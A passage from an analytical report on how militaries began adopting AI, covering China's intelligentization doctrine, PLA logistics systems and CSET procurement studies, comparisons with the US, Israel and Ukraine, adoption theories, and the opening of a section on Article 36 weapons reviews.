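Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three stages. Mechanization means modern vehicles and equipment, informatization means networks and data, and intelligentization means building AI into everything the forces do. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes how intelligentization became official policy. In 2017 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress that the PLA should speed it up. The 2019 defence white paper noted the PLA's growing attention to "intelligence" in warfare, and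 under the next five-year plan, the military was to develop all three stages together.

The term may be older. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) dates its first mention to China's 2015 defence white paper. If that is right, China announced military AI before the Pentagon set up Maven, but a term in a white paper doesn't show that any unit had a working system.

The stages overlap. In 2020 the PLA said it had "basically achieved" mechanization, and it set 2027 as the date for completing both mechanization and informatization. The analyst Dean Cheng, whom Fedasiuk and colleagues quote, observed that some units were linking sensors to weapons while others were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones. One advanced unit is therefore weak evidence about the PLA as a whole.

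None of these accounts of the doctrine puts logistics first. The PLA's newspaper has described a future in which "machine-on-machine" warfare replaces fighting between people. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But the doctrine doesn't put targeting first either. According to Bresnick, the PLA has published no official guidance on how AI fits into its way of fighting, and it deliberately keeps its definitions vague. China has no known equivalent of Jack Shanahan's plan for the JAIC, which put work on repairs and wildfires before work on weapons.

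### The three layers of the logistics plan

The PLA created the Joint Logistics Support Force (JLSF) in 2016. According to Defense One's *Inside China’s nascent, AI-powered military logistics system*, the JLSF runs support centres, depots and information systems for each theatre, or regional command. It combines supply for the army, navy, air force and rocket force in one network, and uses data from units, bases and civilian contractors to plan supply across theatres.

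This support work is intended for a possible war over Taiwan. American studies cited by Defense One argue that supply would shape any campaign against the island, and that the PLA has built up ports, shipping, fuel networks and depots to keep its forces operating under fire.

The planned system has three layers: sensing what units need, scheduling deliveries and carrying supplies the last stretch without a driver or pilot.

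Sensing demand means replacing periodic reports from units with continuous data on equipment and stocks. The most developed part is a set of "public warehouses". Units borrow tents and generators from a shared pool when they arrive at an exercise, instead of hauling their own each time. By late 2024 the prototype warehouses held more than 100,000 items and had processed nearly 80,000 loans. At training bases in Xinjiang, units can order tents, camouflage nets and oxygen machines in advance. A warehouse in Liaoyang puts a QR code on each item so that units can search the stock online.

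PLA fuel depots are getting sensors that automatically report each tank's condition and fuel level through the Military Oil Internet-of-Things Platform. Commanders used to rely on periodic checks.

These systems are useful, but they are ordinary digitisation. A QR code identifies a tent, a database records who has borrowed it, and a fuel gauge transmits a reading. None of these learns from examples. Official coverage describes the fuel platform as part of a five-year effort at warehouse *informatization*, which is the stage before AI in China's scheme.

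AI could matter more in scheduling. The PLA is testing an app called Xueyu with field units in Tibet. Units submit orders, and a central platform pools them and plans the distribution, using priority rules to share out scarce lorries, aircraft and storage space. Suppose two mountain posts on the same road order fuel and a third orders medical oxygen. The platform can send the oxygen first and put both loads of fuel on one lorry.

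A few rules written by a programmer are enough for that. The software would be using machine learning if it had learned from earlier winters how fast each post burns fuel, and sent a lorry before anyone placed an order. Defense One lists AI-enabled predictive planning among the technologies the PLA is testing, but everything it reports about Xueyu could be done without a learned model.

The PLA already routinely orders goods online. In 2021 the delivery company JD Logistics said it handled more than 60 per cent of orders on the PLA's online procurement mall. The company's figure is evidence of online shopping rather than AI.

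For the last stretch of delivery, the PLA has practised using cargo drones to fly rations and spare parts to high-altitude and coastal units. It has also shown a tracked robot, the Mule-200, that carries ammunition alongside soldiers on foot. Like Ukraine's supply robots, these machines may not use machine learning.

| Layer | Goal | Trial, prototype or display | Closest to routine use | Where AI would come in |
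|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing demand | Automatic sensing of needs; one database of supplies | Public warehouses | Tagged stock and loans at some bases; fuel sensors | Forecasting demand from the records |
| Scheduling | "Intelligent decision-making" in supply command | Xueyu app in Tibet | Online procurement mall | Learning each unit's consumption and planning ahead |
| Unmanned delivery | Supply by drone or robot where roads fail | Cargo drones in exercises; Mule-200 | No known example | Navigating without a pilot or driver |

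The parts of the system closest to daily use contain the least AI, and those that would need it are still plans or trials. Most of the details come from official Chinese newspapers and military documents. Chinese officials have a strong incentive to make the system sound advanced, and Defense One reports no independent test of it.

The digitisation may still be a step towards AI, since a model cannot be trained on a depot's records until they are digital.

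Two PLA logistics officers, quoted by Fedasiuk and colleagues, wrote that with big data and cloud computing the PLA would no longer need large reserves, because supplies would arrive where and when units required them. This depends on the network staying up, and Defense One points out that the shared platforms and data hubs would be targets in a war. If an attack disabled them, a unit that had relied on a forecast and run down its reserves would be worse off than one that had kept full stores and paper records.

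### What the PLA bought in 2020

Contracts are better evidence than plans because they show what someone was willing to pay for. *Harnessed Lightning*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws on 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to complete combat drones.

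The researchers searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and got 523 hits. They checked each one and discarded 180, such as contracts for military education that the term "learning" had picked up. The remaining 343 contracts, 1.9 per cent of the public total, were related to AI or autonomy, and the researchers sorted them by use.

| Use | Contracts | Share of 343 |
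|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Unclassified | 41 | 12% |

Support work makes up a minority of the contracts, whether or not it includes ISR. Maintenance, logistics and training account for 60 contracts, or 17 per cent of the total. Adding ISR brings the figure to 123, or 36 per cent. Excluding the unclassified contracts raises these shares only to 20 and 41 per cent.

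In 2020, the PLA was publicly buying AI for support and for the clearest combat uses at almost the same rate. There were 60 contracts for support and a combined 58 for information and electronic warfare, command and control, and target recognition.

In *We spent a year investigating what the Chinese army is buying*, an article for Politico Magazine, the study's lead author, Fedasiuk (2021), counted intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance among the "back-office tasks" that he thought were China's most promising uses of AI so far. This supports the 36 per cent figure, but the purchases are more mixed. Software for processing foreign-language text, which the PLA's Strategic Support Force ordered in November 2020, is clearly for back-office work. The navy's July 2020 contract for mapping the ocean floor is harder to class that way. The supplier also sells a towed scanner that Fedasiuk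 and colleagues thought could help detect American submarines in a crisis.

Vehicles are the bigger problem, because the category includes machines for both combat and supply. The Ground Force ordered an autonomous tanker truck in June 2020, and the Strategic Support Force was experimenting with drones to supply troops near the disputed border with India. Both are clearly logistics. The Ground Force also placed an order worth about $900,000 for "drone swarm targets". If gunners practise shooting at these swarms, they are training equipment. If all 121 vehicles were for support, which is very unlikely, support would account for 53 per cent of the contracts. The true share is probably somewhat above 17 per cent and well below half.

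China's maintenance contracts resemble the American ones. In November 2020 the Ground Force and the Strategic Support Force awarded predictive maintenance contracts, one of them to a company that uses AI to recognise mechanical noise. A worn bearing sounds different from a new one, so a model trained on recordings could flag the machine before it breaks. The Ground Force also paid for software to check the quality of ammunition shells and to predict equipment failures. China's main state-owned space company, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), spent $800,000 on each of two systems for testing satellites.

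The JLSF was not among the 12 biggest buyers. CASC led with 82 contracts, followed by the Strategic Support Force with 65, the Ground Force with 58 and the navy with 51. The list includes institutions with only three contracts, so the JLSF, which is at the centre of the smart logistics plan, is unlikely to have bought much AI through public contracts that year. Other parts of the PLA may have bought systems that its depots use.

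The services also differed. The Ground Force leaned towards maintenance, while the Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, leaned towards information warfare. Of the Rocket Force's four contracts, one was for forecasting maintenance and supply use, and another was for a "smart communications warehouse". Four contracts are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how the answer could depend on the service examined.

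### What the 343 contracts leave out

The sorting was partly a matter of judgment. As a check, the researchers also had Elicit, an AI research tool, label the contracts. Its labels matched theirs half the time at first, and 62 per cent of the time after they revised some labels. Where the two still differed, the researchers kept their own labels.

The study also defines AI more broadly than machine learning, including off-the-shelf drones and automatic weather monitoring. Nearly all the vehicle contracts described the product as "intelligent", but the researchers could not tell what that meant. Some of the 343 contracts, probably including many of those for vehicles, would therefore not count as AI under the definition used for the other three countries.

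Most of the money is also missing from the public contracts. Only 205 of them gave a price. Those averaged $240,000, the largest was worth $3 million, and together they came to about $49 million. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They assume that AI takes 1.9 per cent of the whole equipment budget of about $86 billion, the same share as in the public contracts. If the estimate is right, the contracts with prices amount to about 3 per cent of a year's spending.

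Secrecy probably distorts the shares as well as the total. The researchers' count excludes the confidential or secret records, which were about a quarter of the 66,207. They think the most expensive AI projects and the most important command systems are probably classified. A military has more reason to hide software that picks targets than software that tracks supplies, so support probably makes up a smaller share of all the PLA's AI than of its public purchases.

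The same caution applies to the 14 contracts for target recognition, because some went to universities and institutes still in the early stages of developing the technology. But state laboratories were openly working on AI to help missiles recognise their targets, even though the government has publicly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It defines those weapons very narrowly.

Even a complete list of the PLA's contracts for these eight months would not show what came first, because the contracts date from 2020, five years after the white paper in which Fedasiuk and colleagues found the first mention of intelligentization.

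### A wish list for command and targeting

CSET has since studied what the PLA asked companies to build. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, began with more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request for proposals invites companies to bid, so it comes before any contract and long before regular use. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find the requests, and a language model to translate them. They then read many of the requests and checked the translations against the Chinese.

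They found the PLA pursuing AI in every domain of war. Some requests were for decision-support systems that would predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of fake video, audio and images in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces.

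Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by sound, spot camouflaged soldiers and help missiles distinguish a target from its background. Many requests seemed aimed at American strengths, especially submarines and satellites.

Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. This complicates oversight, because the officers who most need the software's help may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

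Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and prototyping. None was for a major weapons system. The PLA may have abandoned many of these projects, or found no company able to carry them out.

The study cannot show how much of the PLA's AI is for logistics, and its findings would be the same whether logistics made up 5 per cent of the 9,000 requests or 50 per cent. The researchers selected requests related to command, communications, cyber, intelligence and targeting. They largely left out vehicles, engineering, education and training, and maintenance and supply were outside their subject. They also chose not to count requests by task, because many covered several tasks or gave too little detail.

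Comparing this study with the earlier one can't establish that the PLA has moved from support towards combat, because the earlier study counted contracts across all uses, while this one describes requests in a few chosen areas. Command and target recognition were the two smallest categories in the earlier study, but the PLA may well have sent out just as many requests for command software in 2020.

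### Whether the 2,857 award notices can help

A third CSET study seems better suited to the question, since it covers contracts and doesn't exclude logistics. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They list logistics systems among the goods the PLA bought, along with drones, language models and virtual reality.

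But they wanted to know who sells AI to the PLA, so they sorted the contracts by supplier rather than by use. The notices name 1,560 winners, of which 338 won at least two contracts. Among those 338, companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. The results don't show what share of the contracts was for logistics.

Sorting the same notices by use, even carefully, would leave a wide margin of error. The titles are often too vague. A "UAV virtual simulation training system", worth $222,111, is clearly for training, but "The Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", worth almost $700,000, could be for a warehouse or a missile. McFaul and colleagues also excluded medical systems, which many people would count as support, and their data are missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023.

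The older contracts are easier to recheck because CSET has published the raw award data behind *Harnessed Lightning*. Procurement notices are one of the few ways outsiders can follow what the PLA does with AI, but Probasco and colleagues say the requests they used are no longer online.

None of the three studies establishes when ordinary units began using any of these systems. The closest evidence comes from McFaul and colleagues, who report that the Rocket Force has flown a combat drone, the TB-001, on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. These flights show that the drone is in regular use, but not that it uses machine learning.

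### Chinese experts on what is missing

Chinese specialists are often less impressed by the PLA's progress than American officials are. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the arms industry wrote 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that, compared with other military powers, China's military AI was "still in its infancy".

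Data was one of their main worries. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it, which leads to errors and makes the data hard to share. Others said the PLA tracks its data poorly.

Several authors also pointed to China's lack of recent combat. Models for weapons need examples from battle, and the PLA has almost none of its own. It can use data from exercises instead, but exercises lack the scale and intensity of war, so a model trained on them might behave differently in a real fight. Some doubted that fighting a war would solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly.

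They also worried about testing. Developers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the trials they can run are expensive and sometimes dangerous. David Parnas made much the same objection to American missile defence software in the 1980s. The Chinese authors added that the PLA lacks standards for such tests. They wanted developers to test each part by itself and then as part of the larger system, since a drone that flies well alone may fail in a swarm.

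Many of the writers didn't think current AI was ready. They didn't trust it to be predictable or controllable, and some feared that it would attack civilians or China's own troops.

If the experts are right, Lindsay and Goldfarb's theory about plentiful data makes China a strong candidate for starting with support. In peacetime, lorries, engines and depots produce data every day, but there is no combat to collect data from. Yet in these articles, some authors were still urging the PLA to develop fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance. Paper records may be part of the reason, because they make the data worse for repair models as well as for weapons.

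Some intelligence work also has plentiful data in peacetime. Most large ships broadcast their positions, and in the summer of 2020 the navy's submarine academy bought this tracking data in bulk from a company that advertised updates every five minutes. A model can learn normal shipping patterns from peacetime data like this. The same theory that favours using AI for repairs therefore also favours using it to watch the sea, and the PLA was paying for both.

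Bresnick cautions that the people who wrote the articles may not know about the PLA's most advanced systems, and that those who do could not write about them freely. Censorship may also have removed harsher criticism. The articles stop in 2022, so they can't show whether the newer warehouses and fuel sensors have improved the data.

### Parallel purchases and an unknown order of use

The contracts show no support-first phase if ISR counts as non-support work. In the earliest period CSET has counted, the PLA awarded 63 public contracts for ISR, 60 for logistics and training, and 58 for the clearest combat functions. Even without ISR, the PLA was buying AI for combat about as often as for support.

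Open sources don't currently show the order in which Chinese units began to *use* AI. In 2017, a Chinese depot could have been using a model for repairs, and another unit could have been using one to identify American ships in satellite images.

China therefore neither confirms nor refutes the strongest form of the support-first claim, that every military starts with support software. It counts slightly against the more careful form, that militaries start there by default in peacetime. On that view, China's military, with no war to fight and little combat data, should have been buying mostly support software in 2020, and as far as the public contracts show, it wasn't. This is only weak evidence because a logistics phase could have ended before CSET's records begin.

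The weakest form of the claim is that some militaries choose to begin with support. For China to be an example, it would need a plan that put logistics ahead of other uses of AI. The JLSF's plan only describes how logistics should work. Because the JLSF is devoted to logistics, it would naturally start there, whatever the rest of the military was doing.

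## Is there a general rule, and what explains the differences?

The American, Israeli and Ukrainian armed forces all seem to have started with machine learning that interprets information about an enemy. Open sources do not show what China's started with. The table compares the four countries on each meaning of "first". "Medium" confidence means the date is well supported but something earlier may have gone unnoticed. "Low" means the entry depends on an ambiguous account or on records that start late. No entry is rated "high", because an earlier secret programme or forgotten announcement could come to light for any of them.

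| Country | First announced | First funded | First fielded | First used at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Drone video analysis, 2017 (medium) | Drone video analysis, 2017 (medium) | Drone video analysis, December 2017 (medium) | Intelligence and targeting, by May 2025 (low) |
| Israel | Rocket-launch forecasting, by 2017 (medium) | Translation and analysis of intercepts, about 2013 (low) | Rocket-launch forecasting, 2014 (low) | Target nomination, 2021 to 2023 (medium) |
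| Ukraine | Vehicle detection, by September 2024 (low) | AI-guided drones, 2024 (low) | Vehicle recognition from roadside cameras, 2022 (medium) | Vehicle detection in drone video, by September 2024 (medium) |
| China | AI in every function, 2015 or 2017 (medium) | Vehicles, intelligence and support together, by 2020 (low) | Unknown | Unknown |

There is a real risk of missing earlier announcements that have been forgotten. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls Project Maven, the drone video programme, the US military's first AI project, but it also describes the Perceptron, a machine the US Navy created in 1958 to learn tasks as a person does. The New York Times reported that the Perceptron would soon learn to walk, talk and write. It never did, but its announcement came 59 years before Maven.

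Israel's rocket forecasts rate "low" for a different reason. The officer who described them called the method "big data", which does not necessarily involve machine learning.

### What is left of the support-first claim

The verdict depends heavily on how one classifies intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

If ISR does not count as support, the claim that every military starts with support fails for all three countries whose starting point is known. A more careful claim, that militaries start with support unless a major war intervenes, still fails for two of them, because neither the United States in 2017 nor Israel in the 2010s was fighting a major war when it began. Counting smaller conflicts, such as the bombing of the Islamic State group, as war would remove both exceptions, but the claim would then cover only countries that were not fighting at all. China is the only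 one of the four that qualifies, and it is not known which uses it adopted first.

The claim fits the evidence better if ISR is left out of the comparison. The United States then fits, because its 2019 helicopter model came before any dated American use of AI for targeting. Ukraine still refutes the strongest version. Israel is the only exception to the careful version, and a weak one, since evidence of an early Israeli support tool could remove it. *The Very Long Game*, which compares 25 countries as of late 2023 and early 2024, reports that the Israeli military uses AI to identify promising future commanders, tailor training and predict which soldiers will extend their service. These are plainly support uses and could qualify, but the book's introduction gives no starting dates for them.

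On a generous reading, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) counts as support. All three countries with a known starting point then began with support, and even the strongest version of the rule holds. But this reading removes what made the rule reassuring, which was that early mistakes in support work would mostly waste time and money. The same can't be assumed of software that identifies Russian lorries on a road for an army at war.

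The weakest version of the rule, that some militaries choose to begin with support, is the hardest to disprove, because evidence from four countries cannot refute a claim about "some militaries". None of the four armed forces is an example unless intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance count as support. In that case Maven arguably qualifies, since officials picked drone video partly because the task was narrow. The JAIC does not make the US military an example, because it was only one office.

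"Intelligence first" describes the evidence better than "support first". *The Very Long Game* found that the most common fielded use of AI across its 25 countries was in combination with uncrewed vehicles and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, followed by target detection and data analysis. Almost half the countries used it for predictive maintenance and logistics, and about as many for simulated training. These figures show which uses were widespread by early 2024 rather than which came first, but they make it less likely that the three countries are unusual.

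### Five explanations

*A war under way.* Of the four countries, Ukraine fits this explanation. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes a wartime system in which public fundraising pays for a battlefield need within days and a government programme, Brave1, moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Ruzic argues that other countries can copy parts of this system, such as placing engineers with units, but not the existential threat that makes people tolerate the risks.

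A military can start using AI for targeting without an ongoing major war. Israel set up its AI targeting directorate in 2019 and had the Gospel system by 2020, between large campaigns. War also does not determine what a military first uses AI for. The United States was still fighting the Islamic State group when the JAIC began work on helicopter engines.

War has a clearer effect on speed, though it doesn't fully explain it. Steckler notes that the US Army took twelve years, from 2013 to 2025, to settle on a new fitness test, and he expects similar inertia to slow military AI in peacetime or even a limited war. But Maven went from a memo to live missions in under eight months during a limited war.

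One factor is whether a country already had data and organisations in place. Israel is the best example, because of Unit 8200's intercepts and target bank. In early 2022 Ukraine had no comparable store of data and no significant military AI programme, but its volunteers soon built a usable dataset from roadside footage. A large store of data therefore helps, but a country can start without one if the need is urgent enough.

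One possible explanation is who builds the software, since builders may make what the people around them need. This fits Ukraine, where volunteers worked with soldiers who wanted to know where the enemy was. Kreps gives a different account of Delta's origin, calling it a top-down programme developed under NATO sponsorship. The volunteer account seems better supported, because the volunteers' military unit was disbanded in 2019, which would be odd if they had been building a top-down programme. Kreps may be thinking of the NATO exercises that have tested Delta since that year.

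The type of builder can't explain why Israel, Ukraine and the United States all began with intelligence, because Israel relied on a state unit, Ukraine on volunteers and the United States on contractors. The US case also fits this explanation poorly because its contractors have supplied drone video software, maintenance tools and office chatbots, so the buyer chose the function.

If a country's voters, employees or companies object to AI in weapons, its government has a reason to start with a harmless use. The JAIC's wildfire project fits this explanation at least in part, because the JAIC's director valued a mission that wary technology companies would be glad to join. Maven fits less well, because it started before Google's employees protested.

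China fits this explanation least well. Its military faces no comparable protest, so it should have had little reason to start with gentler uses. Yet in 2020 its public contracts included about as many for support work as for the functions most clearly tied to combat.

Domestic politics can also push towards combat. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that AI lets democracies fight with less risk to their soldiers and lets autocracies rely less on people they do not trust. This explanation has the least evidence of the five, because nobody in these debates has measured these political pressures in any of the four countries.

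Differences in what states choose to publicise could make countries look different even if they are not. This explanation fits Israel, whose military has advertised AI targeting for years while its personnel software has attracted little notice. Ukraine also has good reason to advertise its battlefield software, but the explanation does not fit there, because CSIS found so little military AI of any kind before 2022 that earlier, unpublicised use in Ukraine's depots is unlikely.

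Publicity probably explains the American *reputation* for starting with support tasks. The Pentagon told reporters that its new AI centre's first projects were on repairs and wildfires, more than a year after Maven was first used in war.

None of the five explanations is enough to account for the starting point, and it may be a mistake to expect one to be, since the starting point hardly varies in the three countries where it is known. These countries differ more in what they did next. Israel went on to target nomination, Ukraine to guidance for small drones, and the United States to a targeting system for its large headquarters. Each step addressed a shortage: targets in Israel, reliable radio links in Ukraine, and staff time in American headquarters. Being at war matters a great deal here because it determines which shortages do the most harm.

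### What the theories predict

The theory closest to the support-first claim comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), who argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that good data and clear judgment become more valuable as prediction gets easier. "Prediction" here means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank, and "judgment" means deciding how much each outcome matters. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay gives the example of a weather forecast. The forecast gives the probability of rain, but whether you should carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

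An earlier essay by the same pair, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by these two conditions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment can be defined in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: errors in targeting |
| **Judgment is difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

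Three of the four countries apparently started with intelligence, in the bottom left cell. If militaries adopted AI where it works best, all four would have started in the top left cell. Even in China, which should fit this theory best, support work was a minority of public AI contracts in 2020.

The theory better explains the form that AI took. It expects people and machines to work together on intelligence, and in the three countries software flagged objects or proposed targets while analysts formally kept the decision. It also helps explain what went wrong. Israel's early targeting software had plenty of data but few lookalikes to learn from, which moved the work towards the risky top right cell. The essay also predicts that an adversary will respond to good AI by changing the problem, as Russian forces did in Ukraine with decoys and camouflage.

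The theory is about where AI performs well, so the order of adoption can neither confirm nor refute it. A test would compare how well AI performs in repair shops and in intelligence units, but no such comparison exists for any of the four countries.

But their assumption that logistics will have good data, because peacetime bureaucracy structures it well, looks doubtful. The JAIC had miscoded repair records, and the Chinese military had paper ones. A drone camera, by contrast, produces digital video without anyone filling in a form. People still have to label the images, but most people can recognise a lorry, whereas finding out why an engine failed may mean taking it apart. This may be part of why intelligence came first.

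Lindsay's own later work fits the historical record better. In 2023 he argued that a task is easier to automate the more *institutionalised* it is, meaning the more that standards, routines and shared rules govern it. He listed intelligence analysis as a promising area, alongside logistics, personnel and medicine. Israel's target bank fits this argument well because it has fixed rules on sources and approvals, and decades of surveillance of the same small territory. The argument fits Ukraine badly because one of Lindsay's conditions, borrowed from research on civilian automation, is that whatever the software learns should not change quickly, and Russian forces sometimes adapted within two or three days. Ukraine used AI anyway and kept updating it.

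Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, focuses on the organisation instead of the task. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that to adopt an innovation, a military needs both the money to buy or build it and the capacity to make the changes it requires in recruiting, training or operations. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a way to find targets for battleships, the ships it was best at using. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and transformed naval war.

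Horowitz applied this to AI in 2018 and singled out Maven as easy to adopt. Software that sorts drone footage threatens no high-status job and leaves the services working much as before. He thought battle management would be harder to adopt because it needs new specialists and a promotion system that rewards them. He also cited the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, as a disruptive system that bureaucratic resistance had stopped.

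The American record follows this closely. Object detection reached analysts within months, but the system that links detections to weapons did not reach every combatant command until 2026. Ukraine fits as well. The military leadership neglected the volunteers until an invasion seemed imminent. The software then spread fast, partly because it was cheap and drew on commercial technology, which Horowitz expects to spread faster than purely military inventions.

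Israel is harder for him to explain, because Yossi Sariel's reorganisation of Unit 8200 was the kind of upheaval he expects to slow adoption. One possible answer is that the unit still took the easy step first, since the reorganisation came in 2021, years after the unit's first tools.

The theory predicts that China's early purchases will be ones that don't change its command structure. Command and target recognition were indeed among the smallest categories in the 2020 contracts, but they are also the categories China is most likely to keep secret.

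Horowitz's theory explains why intelligence came before battle management, but not why it came before maintenance. Maintenance software is also cheap and doesn't threaten fighter pilots' careers.

The third theory is about culture. In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the political scientist Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision weapons and digital sensors. He found that Soviet officers worked out the theory early, without much of the technology. The Americans built the technology first and theorised later, and the Israelis used it in battle before they had much theory. He attributed these differences to national habits of thought.

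Military AI shows some of the same pattern. Israel's targeting directorate was running before Sariel published his book on the subject. *The Very Long Game*, citing Adamsky, describes Israel's approach to defence AI as an "organized mess" that gets results but makes poor use of the country's technology base. The Pentagon issued its AI strategy in 2018, after Maven's algorithms were in use. China announced a grand doctrine years before any unit is known to have used AI, which resembles the Soviet pattern, although Adamsky's comparison did not cover China.

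But China publishes doctrine and hides practice, so its theory could appear to have come first even if it did not. Ukraine, also outside Adamsky's comparison, built first and theorised later, which the pressure of invasion explains at least as well as culture does. His theory concerns the order in which ideas, technology and use arrive. It does not explain why a military would begin with intelligence or with repairs, and three militaries with quite different habits began with the same kind of use.

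### Do the routes lead to the same tools?

By 2026, Maven, Delta and Israel's shared operational map each combined information from many sources on one screen. Maven and Delta also detect possible targets in video and help users assign weapons to them. Maven has added language models, and the Israeli military has built software that answers commanders' questions in plain language. China asked companies for such tools in 2023 and 2024, but no public source shows that its units use them.

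The resemblance has a technical cause. The Hoover Institution essay describes automatic target recognition as the source of almost every military AI system, because most military problems begin with finding something before the enemy does. It adds that most advanced militaries are developing decision-support systems. Imitation also contributes to the resemblance. *The Very Long Game* reports that many countries copy American concepts and organisations, not always well. Taiwan modelled a pilot AI project on an American one, and the book's chapter on Taiwan calls the result "far-reaching but conceptually ill-informed".

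Militaries that began with intelligence are also adding support functions. The American military is extending Maven into supply and budgeting, and Ukraine has added supply missions to Delta. These militaries may end up with much the same software as one that began with repairs.

So how a military began using AI probably has less effect each year on which tools it owns, but it may still affect how people use them. Kreps reports that NATO officials at an air station in Sicily acknowledged that allies are deploying AI systems with their own confidence thresholds and operational rules, so two countries can read the same data differently. Ukraine's habit of leaving strikes to local commanders can also persist even when militaries share software.

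Countries have converged less on weapons. *The Very Long Game* found that all 25 countries it covered take the same broad approach, in which AI learns from large amounts of data and a human stays in control. But it named Ukraine and Israel as obvious candidates to give machines more autonomy, because both see battlefield value in it. Ruzic reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which can steer their own final attack, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

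Physical limits slow militaries' convergence on similar uses of AI. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Command posts have room for better hardware, which is one reason to expect convergence there sooner than in the air.

### How far four cases can go

Four cases are too few to choose among five explanations. Several combinations of war, data and politics fit the record equally well, and a fifth country could overturn whichever looks best today. The four are also not a random sample, since all are large or unusually active military powers. The careful version of the support-first claim most needs testing in small countries that are at peace and have open records, and none of the four fits that description. The 25-country study includes better candidates, such as Denmark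 and Singapore, but its overview covers what they use, not the order in which they adopted it. By the study's own account, its summary also sometimes treats a single project as a national priority.

Some of these countries are also more secretive than others, so new evidence is more likely to change the conclusion about Israel than the one about Ukraine. For China, almost any dated record would improve what we know. Ruzic says he deduced his model of Chinese adoption from outside indicators because the institutions are opaque.

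The four countries also learn from and supply one another, so they are not independent cases. The United States and China watch each other's military AI closely. Israel has used models from Microsoft and OpenAI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded the Bumblebee drones, and Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, also tests its technology in Ukraine. "Intelligence first" may therefore reflect the spread of the same commercial software for recognising images and translating speech, more than three armies reaching the same conclusion independently. Israel at least was not copying Maven, since Unit 8200 was testing translation tools about four years before Maven existed. Ukraine's volunteers began in 2022, when they could already have read about Maven.

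## Which rules and approvals apply before each kind of system is used?

Armed forces usually have a procedure for approving new weapons. Far fewer rules apply to software that helps people find targets, which is apparently what the American, Israeli and Ukrainian militaries first used AI for. The approval a system needs therefore depends heavily on how officials classify it. A model that spots lorries may need no special approval as an intelligence tool, but it may need two rounds of senior approval once it chooses targets for an armed drone.

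### The duty to review new weapons

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In this check, called a legal weapons review, the reviewer asks, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military target and whether it causes needless suffering.

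Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It binds China and Ukraine, which are parties to the treaty. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel has done neither. The Pentagon has nonetheless required new weapons to undergo legal review since 1974, and Israeli military lawyers also advise on them. The treaty creates no body to inspect the reviews, and states do not have to publish them. As a result, more is known about the process in the United States than in China, even though the article does not bind the United States.

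Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 reviews must cover target-finding software. Some argue that it is a "means" or "method" of warfare because it affects whom an army attacks and how quickly. The usual objection is that maps and binoculars do this too, and nobody reviews them. Extending Article 36 to such software would achieve little unless reviewers also had to examine its error rates. Almost any software that detects lorries has some lawful use, so a reviewer could approve it in good faith without asking how often it mistakes an ambulance for an ammunition lorry.

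### The American directive on autonomous weapons

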